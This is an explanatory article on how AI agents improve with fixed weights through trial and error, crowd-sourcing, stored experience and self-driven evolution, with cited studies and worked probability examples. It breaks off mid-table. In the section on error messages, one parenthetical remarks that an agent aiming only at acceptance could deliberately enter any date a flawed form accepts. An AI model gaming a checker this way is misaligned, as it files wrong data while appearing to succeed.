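# How AI Agents Gain Skills Without Retraining: Trial and Error, Crowd-Sourcing, Accumulated Experience and Self-Driven Evolution

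## How an agent can improve while its model stays fixed

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by running a language model in a loop. The model reads an instruction, picks an action such as opening a file or filling in a form, receives the result, and picks again until it finishes or gives up. The obvious way to improve an agent is to train its model further, but an agent can also improve while its model stays fixed. It can try again after a failure, compare its answer with those of other agents, keep notes for next time, or rewrite its own instructions.

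### The model and what surrounds it

The base model is the trained language model inside the agent. Its response to a given input depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training sets. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, for instance on several thousand examples of a task done well. Without fine-tuning, the weights stay fixed, and earlier work can affect the model's responses only if another part of the agent includes a record of that work in the model's input. The context window limits how much text the model can read at once, and the instructions, the task, any notes and the history of the current attempt must all fit within it.

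The rest of the agent is the harness. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) defines it as the prompt (the instructions the model receives as text), notes, tools and control logic around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the same thing a scaffold and writes the agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic such as scheduling or safety constraints. The agent's behaviour depends on both θ and Σ, so changing Σ alone can change it.

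*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the harness can do with a hypothetical software agent that must add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the result for review. With a bare model, one fragile prompt has to hold the layout of the code, the project's conventions and the state of the work. A good harness supplies the layout from a stored project memory and the conventions from written skill documents, forces tool calls into the correct format, and checks each output before the agent continues. The paper argues that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes of this kind rather than from a different base model. This is the reviewers' judgement rather than a measured result, but it explains why so much recent work goes into the harness.

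*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists three drawbacks of changing a model's weights: it requires training infrastructure, it can destroy old abilities, and every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks. Ren and colleagues add that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but less stable.

### The classification of Wang and colleagues

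The usual starting point for sorting these methods is a survey that first circulated in 2023 and later appeared in *Frontiers of Computer Science*. In it, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, distinguish three ways in which an agent can acquire a capability:

1. Fine-tuning, on data from human annotators, from other language models or from real use.
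2. Prompt engineering, which means writing helpful material into the prompt, such as a few worked examples with their reasoning steps.
3. "Mechanism engineering", their own term for adding specialised modules, working rules and other machinery around the model.

"A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents" divides the ways of gaining capabilities by period. Older machine learning had only training on data, large language models made prompting possible, and agents added mechanisms. The survey then divides mechanism engineering into trial and error, crowd-sourcing, accumulated experience and self-driven evolution. The systems it cites are dated, but their mechanisms are still in use and the old examples show them clearly.

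In trial and error, the agent acts, a critic judges the action, and the agent uses the criticism in its next attempt. A critic can be a test, an error message, a person or another model. In RoCo, a system for teams of robots, language models propose a sub-task and a path through space for each robot. Software checks whether the robots would collide and whether their joints can reach the planned positions. If a check fails, the failure message goes into every agent's prompt, and the agents continue their discussion until a plan passes.

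Crowd-sourcing here means using a crowd of agents, not people. Several agents answer the same question separately. If they disagree, they read each other's answers and respond again until they reach a consensus.

In experience accumulation, an agent also stores what worked so it can reuse it. GITM, an agent for the building game Minecraft, starts without knowing how to do a task, explores, and saves the sequence of actions once it succeeds. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves the saved sequence. After five successes at the same sub-goal, a language model condenses the saved sequences into one general plan, which replaces them.

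Self-driven evolution is the most loosely defined of the four categories. Wang and colleagues' clearest example is LMA3, an agent that sets its own goals and explores its environment, guided by a reward function, a formula that scores what it does. They also include a system in which a strong model explains problems to a weaker one and another in which a group of agents reassigns its own roles, though neither depends on an agent choosing what to practise. The category is more useful if limited to agents that set their own practice tasks or revise their own instructions and code.

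### The common loop

All four mechanisms fit one formula:

new stored state = update rule (old stored state, trace, feedback)

In symbols, with the condition on the weights written out:

Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, τₜ, rₜ), θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

The stored state S is everything the agent keeps from one task to the next: notes, lessons, skills, instructions and code. The trace τ is the record of what it saw, did and was told during one task, and r is the feedback on that task. The formula simplifies two published ones. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) write the new agent as a function of the old agent, its trace and its feedback, and they also allow the model to change. Ren and colleagues give a separate equation for when the weights stay constant. That equation can use all earlier versions of the scaffold as well as the latest one, so the agent can return to an older version that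 worked better.

Most of the design work goes into the update rule U. It can be as simple as adding a line to a file. In Mitra and Saluja's more elaborate version, a larger "teacher" model proposed a note, the agent tried it on a set of validation tasks, and the system kept or reverted the change. The check that decides whether a change stays is called the acceptance test, and an agent that adds every note it writes has no such test.

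Gao and colleagues also state what a good update rule should achieve. Given a sequence of tasks, it should make the sum of the agent's scores over the whole sequence as large as possible:

maximise over U: score on task 0 + score on task 1 + … + score on task n

By this standard, a note that repairs the task it came from and spoils the next three is a bad note.

Ren and colleagues separate the agent's lasting configuration from its execution state, the plans and recent messages that it discards when a task ends. An agent that retries until it succeeds and then forgets everything has changed only its execution state, so Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ in the formula and the agent is no better prepared for the next task. Gao and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if there is a persistent effect, although their survey also covers feedback-driven prompting as an early form.

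### An example: filing expense claims

Suppose an agent has to file employees' expense claims in an accounting program for which it has no manual. The first claim is for a train ticket bought on 7 October 2026. The agent enters 07/10/2026, and the program rejects the claim with the message "invalid date". The agent then tries 2026-10-07, and the program accepts the claim.

This is trial and error, with the error message as feedback. Without another mechanism, the agent will probably enter 07/10/2026 again the next morning, get the same message and make the same repair.

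Crowd-sourcing might avoid the first rejection. Three agents each propose a date format before sending anything to the program. Two suggest day/month/year, but the third points out that an older entry on the screen reads 2026-09-30, so the other two change their answers. If none of them had noticed the older entry, they would have agreed on the wrong format.

With experience accumulation the agent writes a lesson after the first claim: when entering a date in this program, use year-month-day. It reads the lesson before the second claim, which goes through at once. In the terms of the formula, S₀ was empty, the trace held the two attempts, the feedback was a rejection followed by an acceptance, and S₁ contains one sentence. No weight has changed. The base model could produce a date in that format all along, and what it lacked was the fact that this program wants one. (Whether stored lessons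 ever amount to more than this, to a new ability, is a separate dispute.)

An agent capable of self-driven evolution would go further and practise without being asked. It might open a test copy of the program, try claims in foreign currencies and claims without receipts, and add the results to its own instructions before an employee needs help with such a claim.

Tablan and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the version with lessons. Their agents played a bank's customer-service staff in 97 simulated tasks, with the bank's rules scattered over roughly 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every task four times. The baseline agent could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. The learning agents could also search them, and after each conversation they added one "when this, then that" rule to an initially empty memory. With Mistral Large as the base model, learning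 agents that were told only whether they had succeeded or failed reached 1.6 times the baseline success rate. When they also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, they reached 2.6 times the baseline rate and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

These gains are large, but the agents repeated the same tasks. An agent given the right answer after its first attempt could look it up on its second, so the figure for corrections partly measures recall. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

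### Telling the mechanisms apart

The expense agent behaves differently under each mechanism. The mechanisms differ in where the feedback comes from, what the agent keeps, how long it keeps it, and who chooses the task.

| Mechanism | Source of feedback | What the agent keeps | How long it lasts | Who chooses the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | A critic: a test, an error message, a person or a model | The failed attempt and the criticism | Until the task ends | The user |
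| Crowd-sourcing | The answers of other agents | The answer they settle on | Until the task ends | The user |
| Experience accumulation | The outcome of a task, or a correction afterwards | Past cases, lessons and skills | Across tasks, until something removes it | Usually the user |
| Self-driven evolution | Tests or scores on the agent's own practice | Skills, instructions and code | Across tasks, until the agent revises it | The agent |

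The source of the feedback probably matters most. Wang and colleagues sort feedback by whether it comes from the environment, from people or from models. A rejected claim is external feedback because it does not depend on the model's evaluation of its own work. External feedback can still mislead. If the accounting program had read 07/10/2026 as the tenth of July and accepted it, the agent would have filed a wrong claim and might then have stored the wrong format as a success. It was hard to find a reliable judge long before language models existed. EURISKO, a 1980s program described by Ren and colleagues, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules.

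Real systems can fit more than one row of the table. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that keeps a library of working code, fits two. Wang and colleagues list it under experience accumulation, but elsewhere in their survey they describe it as refining its code by trial and error. Both descriptions are right, because Voyager retries to get a working program and then saves it in the library. It also gets feedback both from error messages when the code runs and from a further check by a model. It makes more sense to treat the four mechanisms as parts that a designer can combine than as separate types of agent.

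Ren and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by sorting methods by the part that changes: the prompt, the memory, the tools or the whole scaffold. Skills still do not fit neatly into one category, since an agent can store the same procedure as a tool, an instruction or a memory entry.

### The limits stated in the survey

Wang and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning can build a large amount of task knowledge into a model but suits only open-source models. They added that prompts and mechanisms work with any model, but the context window limits how much task information they can hold, and there are so many possible prompts and mechanisms that good designs are hard to find.

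An agent can now keep far more than its context window holds, because it stores material outside the model and retrieves only what is relevant to the task, as the banking agents did. The window is still finite, and Zhou and colleagues point out that stored memories and skills compete for space in it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes long coding and research tasks as overflowing fixed windows, even after a year that brought hundreds of papers on agent memory. So the bottleneck has moved from how much an agent can keep to whether it finds the right item when it needs it.

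Programs now do much of the searching through the design space. *HarnessNet* (2026) lists several earlier methods, including OPRO and GEPA, that improve an agent's instructions through repeated search and feedback. Mitra and Saluja measured how much such a search contributes by testing a fixed model of nine billion weights on 2,997 simulated customer-service decisions. With its standard harness, the model got 70.3% of them right. Notes from a search without access to the agent's mistakes raised this to 76.8%, and notes from the same procedure with access to them raised it to 80.9%. About 60% of the total gain therefore came from proposing notes and keeping the better ones.

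This is good evidence that automatic search can improve on the text it starts with, though the task made this easier because the model that wrote the notes already had the target rules and only needed to phrase them well. The improvement also did not appear in complete customer-service conversations, where the agent succeeded in 81.6% of trials with the notes that drew on its mistakes and in 82.9% with its standard harness, a difference well within the margin of error.

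## Trial and error: attempting, being judged and trying again

Trial and error is the simplest of the four mechanisms. The agent acts, a critic judges the result, and the agent revises. Wang and colleagues describe the critic as "pre-defined", meaning that the designer chooses it before the task starts. One of their examples is RAH, an assistant for recommender systems (the software that suggests films or products). RAH predicts how its user will respond to a suggestion and compares the prediction with the real response. If the two differ, a critic writes a description of the failure, which RAH uses in its next action.

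### How it differs from repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Let x be the task, aₖ the agent's k-th attempt and fₖ the critic's feedback on that attempt. The base model M produces the next attempt from everything that has happened so far:

aₖ₊₁ = M(x, a₁, f₁, …, aₖ, fₖ)

The loop ends when the critic accepts an attempt or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

In repeated sampling, the model also attempts the same task many times, and the attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. But each attempt is M(x), with nothing from the earlier ones in the input, and the critic only picks which attempt to return. In trial and error, criticism can raise or lower the odds that later attempts succeed, depending on its quality. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of first attempts and useful criticism doubles that to 40% for each later one. It then succeeds within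 three attempts 71% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 49% for three independent attempts at 20%.

Reinforcement learning also uses trial and error, but a training program uses the scores to change the model's weights. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) borrowed the name for a method that leaves the weights unchanged. They call it "verbal" reinforcement because the feedback is text that the model reads before its next attempt. Text can identify the action that went wrong, which a single score cannot. They acknowledge that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself, or on hand-written rules, and has no formal guarantee of success.

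### Three systems from 2023

DEPS, RoCo and Reflexion ran on GPT-4 or older models, so their scores are out of date. The systems are still useful because criticism comes at a different point in each.

DEPS (*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*) uses a language model to revise a plan when a step fails. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) built it for Minecraft, where obtaining a diamond takes at least 13 sub-goals in the right order. The language model writes the plan, and a separately trained controller carries out each step. When a step fails, a "descriptor" turns the game's status data into a short text about what the agent is carrying and where it is. The language model explains the failure, then writes a new plan with that explanation in its prompt. For example, if a step failed because the agent had only a wooden pickaxe, the new plan has the agent make a stone one first.

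The DEPS team included the explanation because it found that telling a model only whether a sub-goal succeeded is often not enough to repair the plan. Over 71 tasks, the version that described, explained and replanned had an average success rate of 39.4%, compared with 25.8% for Code as Policies, an earlier planner running on the same base model. Adding a trained selector, which picks the sub-goal the agent can finish soonest, raised the DEPS figure to 48.6%, but that gain came from training rather than criticism.

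More rounds of replanning helped, but some tasks gained much more than others. Each round included the selector's choice of sub-goal as well as the explanation and the new plan, so criticism may not account for the whole gain. Success on basic tasks such as making a wooden door rose from 28.6% with the first plan alone to 50.6% with one round and 79.8% with five. On tasks such as making an iron sword, it rose from 0.6% to 2.9% with five rounds, and to 12.6% with no limit on rounds except the time limit and the context window. In a text-only version of the game, which needs no controller, success on the same group of tasks reached 69.6%. The controller therefore probably caused most of the remaining failures in the full game, and better criticism of the plan could not fix those.

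*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) checks each plan before the robots act on it, which suits robots because a collision is hard to undo. It first checks that the plan has the right format and obeys the rules of the task, then checks for reach and collisions. If the plan includes a path, it also checks every point along the path for reach and collisions. If the agents use up their attempts without producing a plan that passes, the round ends and no robot moves.

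Mandi and colleagues also tested a version that threw away failed plans without telling the agents why, but gave them twice as many rounds. It made a sandwich in only 35% of runs, against 80% for the full system, and sorted cubes in 53%, against 93%. On a sweeping task both versions succeeded 95% of the time, because the first plan almost always passed. With 20 runs per task the smaller differences mean little, but the large ones are good evidence that telling agents why a plan failed helps more than giving them extra tries.

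Reflexion criticises a whole attempt and then starts the task again. An actor makes the attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a third component, also a language model, writes a reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads the reflection at the start of its next attempt. In one published example the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searches six drawers, finds the mug, goes to the wrong desk and fails. The reflection notes which desk the lamp is on, and the second attempt goes straight there and succeeds. The agent keeps only the last one to three reflections, so that they fit in the context window. (Keeping lessons for other tasks is a different mechanism, experience accumulation.)

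On ALFWorld, a set of 134 text-based household tasks, the agent solved 130 within 12 trials. The evaluator was a crude rule that triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. A baseline agent that restarted under the same conditions but did not reflect stopped improving after six or seven trials.

The programming results are more informative about critics. Here the model wrote its own evaluator, a set of up to six unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on an example and check the output. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar benchmark. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

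They then tested the system with and without some of its parts on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language. A single attempt solved 60%. Using tests without reflection also solved 60%, using reflection without tests solved 52%, and using both solved 68%. The evidence is thin, since eight percentage points is only four problems. The results do fit their explanation that, without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already right and went on to damage it.

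Reflexion made no progress on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials. The agent's reflections didn't help because the task required varied searches and the agent kept trying similar ones.

### Kinds of critic

These systems used quite different critics, whose value depends on how reliable their verdicts are and how much they explain. A game or an accounting program gives an external verdict, but only on what it checks. Software tests have the same weakness. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. A proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof, is about as close to perfect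 as a critic gets, since any proof it accepts is correct, but few tasks have one.

People can notice errors that software misses. In RoCo's trials with a real robot arm, the object-recognition software often misread the scene, so a plan could pass every check and still have the robot pick up the wrong block. The team completed 17 of 20 runs when its human partner corrected such mistakes, and 13 when the partner did not. The sample is small, and correcting the robot takes a person's time and attention.

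A language model is the most convenient critic because it can judge almost anything in words, but it may miss the same mistakes as the model it judges. Some experiments use an answer key as the critic instead. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this unrealistic, because an agent in real use has no access to the right answers. In Reflexion's tests on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, for example, the agent learned after each trial whether its answer matched the key.

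### The arithmetic of retrying

The success of trial and error depends heavily on the critic. Suppose an agent is right on 20% of attempts, each independent of the others, and a perfect critic accepts only right answers. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the agent succeeds within ten attempts about 89% of the time.

Now let the critic also pass 10% of wrong answers, and let the agent return the first answer that passes. On each attempt there is a 20% chance of a right answer that passes, an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) of a wrong answer that passes, and a 72% chance of a rejection and another try. Of the answers that pass, the share that is right is 0.20 / 0.28, or 71.4%. With p for the agent's accuracy, e for the share of wrong answers that the critic passes and n for the number of attempts, the chance of returning a right answer is:

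p / (p + (1 − p)e) × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − e))ⁿ]

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, and the first does not change.

| Attempts allowed | Perfect critic: right | Flawed critic: right | Flawed critic: wrong answer returned | Flawed critic: nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 57.6% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 71.3% | 28.5% | 0.1% |
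| No limit | 100% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

Going from ten attempts to twenty gains about 2.5 percentage points, while halving the critic's error rate to 5% raises the ceiling from 71% to 83%. The ceiling also depends on the agent. With the original critic, an agent that is right half the time can reach 91%, but one that is right 5% of the time can reach only 34%.

Rejecting a right answer does less harm, because the agent can try again. If the critic never accepts a wrong answer, the only loss is time, but otherwise each extra attempt gives it another chance to accept one. If the critic in the example also rejected 10% of right answers, the ceiling would fall from 71% to 69%.

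Stroebl and colleagues found the same kind of limit in practice. They had models of different strengths write many programs for each task on HumanEval and MBPP, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran them against a larger hidden set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited retries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

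They also added a penalty for wrong answers. In the example above, making any attempt lowers the expected score once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times the reward for a right one (0.20 / 0.08). In their data, when the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. The best number was finite because real tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong.

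Their data came from short programs with human-written tests, and the models are now old, but the problem has persisted in later work. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual grading of maths solutions and found a gap however many solutions the models produced. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and advises remeasuring the critic's error rate whenever the model changes. That is compatible with the earlier finding if stronger models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to catch.

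The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that attempts are independent. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it the same way on the next try, and ten such attempts raise the chance of success much less than ten independent ones would. The obvious remedy is feedback that explains the misunderstanding, if something can supply it.

### Whether a model can judge its own work

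The easiest way to get such feedback is to have the base model review its own answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction and have debated since 2023 whether it works.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue against self-correction by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one in the first place. The model reviews its answer with the same weights and information it used to produce it, so a gap that caused a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it. Asking for a review may even do harm, because the request suggests that something is wrong and can push the model away from a good answer.

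Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. A solution can take a long search to find but only a single calculation to check. A model could fail to find a solution and still be reliable at checking one.

Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. When they used the answer key to stop the loop at the first right answer, the scores rose to 97.5% for GPT-4 on the maths and 89.7% for GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice test. Using the key prevented the models from revising right answers, and on the multiple-choice test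 it also gave the model a signal to try another option when its answer was wrong.

None of the three wordings of the request improved GPT-4-Turbo's score on either test. On the multiple-choice test, the model started at 84.0% and fell to between 81.0% and 83.5% after two reviews, depending on the wording.

Kamoi and colleagues then reviewed the published successes and found that many relied on unfair comparisons. Some used the answer key, and others gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a better one for the review. Huang and colleagues had already shown the effect of a poor first prompt in a task where the model had to write text under set constraints. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

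Kamoi and colleagues took a position between these two. They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks through its own prompted feedback, but they found some tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately, and each check is an easier question than the original. They also found wide agreement that models can use reliable feedback from outside sources. They argued that the bottleneck is producing the feedback, and that for most tasks, recognising errors was no easier than avoiding them for the models of the time.

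### Later tests on reasoning models

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and often question their own steps. If training had solved the problem, these models should catch their own mistakes.

Language models can correct errors in their own reasoning to some extent. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model recovered some of the time, including ordinary models with no advertised training in self-correction. All except the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

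*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models tested were worse at correcting an error in their own output than at correcting the same error when it was presented as coming from outside. Models also used far more correction words, such as "however", when responding to outside errors, and prompting with such words made them correct themselves more often. This weakens the argument of Huang and colleagues, since a model can evidently miss a mistake that it has the knowledge to recognise. The finding suggests that designers could present a model's earlier answer to it as someone else's work.

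In normal use, however, reasoning models seem to make little use of this ability. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models did after first reaching an answer to a maths problem, and found that they mostly confirmed it. Usually, less than 2% of their reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The results on an open-ended task were slightly better. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to produce test questions that followed certain rules, and reflection raised every model's pass rate. But in 85% of reflection attempts, the model repeated the same kind of failure. The reasoning model o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying existing questions, yet chose a question that broke it. Reasoning models gained 3.6 percentage points from reflection and the others gained 11.1, but results varied so widely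 between sessions that this difference may not be real.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared several methods on common sense, maths and programming, and found that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. However, the methods included external feedback and fine-tuning as well as self-review, and reasoning models gained little from the additional correction while taking much longer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports mixed results from asking reasoning models for an explicit second answer. It tested gpt-oss-20b and smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, all well below the strongest models available, so the question remains open for the strongest models.

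Together, these tests weaken the 2023 result. Self-review no longer looks reliably harmful, and some models can correct themselves but rarely do. But a reasoning model has usually done its checking by the time it answers, and asking it to check again tends to add more computation than accuracy. An outside critic is still useful because it can supply facts that reasoning alone would not produce.

### The error message as critic

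The date format in the expense claim is one of those facts. The accounting program requires 2026-10-07, but the agent entered 07/10/2026. The agent can't find this mistake by reasoning carefully about the train ticket, but it can learn of it from the form's error message, because that message comes from the program that sets the rule.

How much an error message helps depends on its content. "Invalid date" identifies the field but not how to fix it. The agent has to work out the explanation itself, as the language model does in DEPS. If it entered 7 October 2026, which is a real date, it can reason that the format must be wrong. If four formats seem equally likely and the program accepts only one of them, an agent that remembers its rejected attempts needs at most four tries. An agent that picks a format at random each time, as in repeated sampling, has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of failing all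 four. If the error message named the required format, the agent would need at most two tries.

The form is also a flawed critic, because it checks whether a date is valid and not whether it is the date on the ticket. A program that read the month first would reject 25/10/2026, because there is no 25th month, but it would take 07/10/2026 for 10 July. An agent that always entered the day first would get a wrong date accepted in this way on 132 days of the year, every date whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. On those days the agent would never retry, since as far as it could tell it had succeeded. (An agent that aimed only at acceptance could also exploit the gap on purpose and enter any date that the form takes.)

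More attempts would not fix this, but a second critic could. Before submitting the claim, the agent could open the program's preview, see how the program has parsed the date, and compare it with the ticket. Telling "10 July" from "7 October" is easier than getting the entry right, and the check relies on the ticket and the program instead of the model's assessment of its own work. Like RoCo's collision checks, it should come before the action, because a claim is harder to correct once the company has paid it.

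## Crowd-sourcing: combining the answers of several agents

A model that reviews its own answer tends to confirm it, so another way to find mistakes is to ask other agents, the "crowd" in Wang and colleagues' terminology. These agents are often copies of one model, and their answers differ only because the model chooses its words with some randomness.

### How a debate works

The survey's example is multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced. It has four steps:

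1. Each agent answers the question separately.
2. The harness copies the other agents' answers, including their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the exchange for a set number of rounds.
4. The group returns the answer the agents agree on, or the most common one if they still differ.

In one of the published examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guesses a total of 225 gems. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong, and arrives at 560. After another exchange it accepts 595, which the second agent has kept as its answer throughout.

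The agents are not guaranteed to agree, but in practice they nearly always did. Du and colleagues found them rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers train models to follow instructions. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

The test of debate used three agents and two rounds on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On 100 school maths problems, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Debate's lead over voting was large on arithmetic, but its four-point lead on school maths is about the size of the margin of error. Debate also had the advantage of more computation, because its agents wrote new answers after reading each other's.

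### Voting and dividing the work

In majority voting, several agents answer separately, without discussion, and a program picks the most common answer. When all the answers come from one model, researchers usually call this self-consistency. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not work directly for essays or for code that can be written correctly in many ways.

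In both voting and debate, every agent works on the whole question, whereas a team of specialists divides it. To analyse a company, one agent might read its official filings, another might read the news, and a third might study its operations. A coordinating agent then combines their findings, which can't be put to a vote because each specialist answers a different question.

Some systems mix these methods, and the rule for making the final decision can also affect results. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

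### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three agents answer independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each agent is right 70% of the time, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. If each is right 40% of the time, it gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, which is worse than asking one agent. By this calculation, voting improves accuracy only when each agent is right more than half the time.

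The calculation depends heavily on the agents answering independently. Suppose three agents, each right 70% of the time, share one answer, right or wrong, in half of all cases and answer independently in the other half. When they share an answer, the vote is only as accurate as a single agent. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 74.2% of cases, so voting improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, half as much as it would if the agents always answered independently.

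| Number of agents | Each right 70%, independent | Each right 70%, one shared answer in half of cases | Each right 40%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% | 26.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 85.0% | 0% |

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same weights. If one copy has learned a false fact, the others probably have too. A vote can still remove calculation slips that random word choice causes in one copy but not in the others. Models with different training are less likely to have the same gaps, so a vote among them can improve accuracy more.

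Different models still share many mistakes. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a finding that the errors of language models are more than 60% correlated, which limits how much any simple way of combining their answers can help. Weaker models can also make a group less accurate than its strongest model alone. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently, their majority answer is right only 79.2% of the time.

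The last column of the table is too pessimistic for some questions, because it counts any case without a right majority as a failure. If each agent has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong ones, two agents that are wrong will usually disagree. A group of three that picks at random when all three answers differ is right 47.2% of the time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves more generally that, with enough independent agents, voting will almost certainly find the right answer as long as that answer is more likely than any other, even if its probability is well below half.

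### Comparisons with equal computing budgets

When three agents debate and each answers three times, the model writes nine answers, so a fair comparison is a vote among nine. According to the table, that can be much stronger than a vote among three.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. Self-consistency usually scored highest where voting was possible. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 82.1% with self-consistency and 74.7% with the original debate method. This comparison is not entirely fair to debate, because the voting agents were told to reason step by step and the agents in the original debate method were not. That instruction alone raised a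 single agent's score from 65.3% to 80.7%. On a set of harder maths problems, debate scored slightly higher than self-consistency, at 75.4% against 74.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. Three of the five methods made many changes of both kinds, and the other two made fewer.

Choi and colleagues found that voting scored higher than debate on average, even though debate used more computation. They took a vote among the first answers of five agents and compared the result with several forms of debate that ran for up to five rounds. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9% with voting and 73.8% with the best form of debate, while Llama3.1-8B scored 72.4% and 69.9%. Qwen's entire gap came from arithmetic problems, of which voting got 99% right and that form of debate got 76%. On the other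 six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate.

The cleanest comparison comes from a more recent paper, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). It tested 23 small open models on 100 questions per task, and matched each debate of three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine answers from the same model.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
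|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
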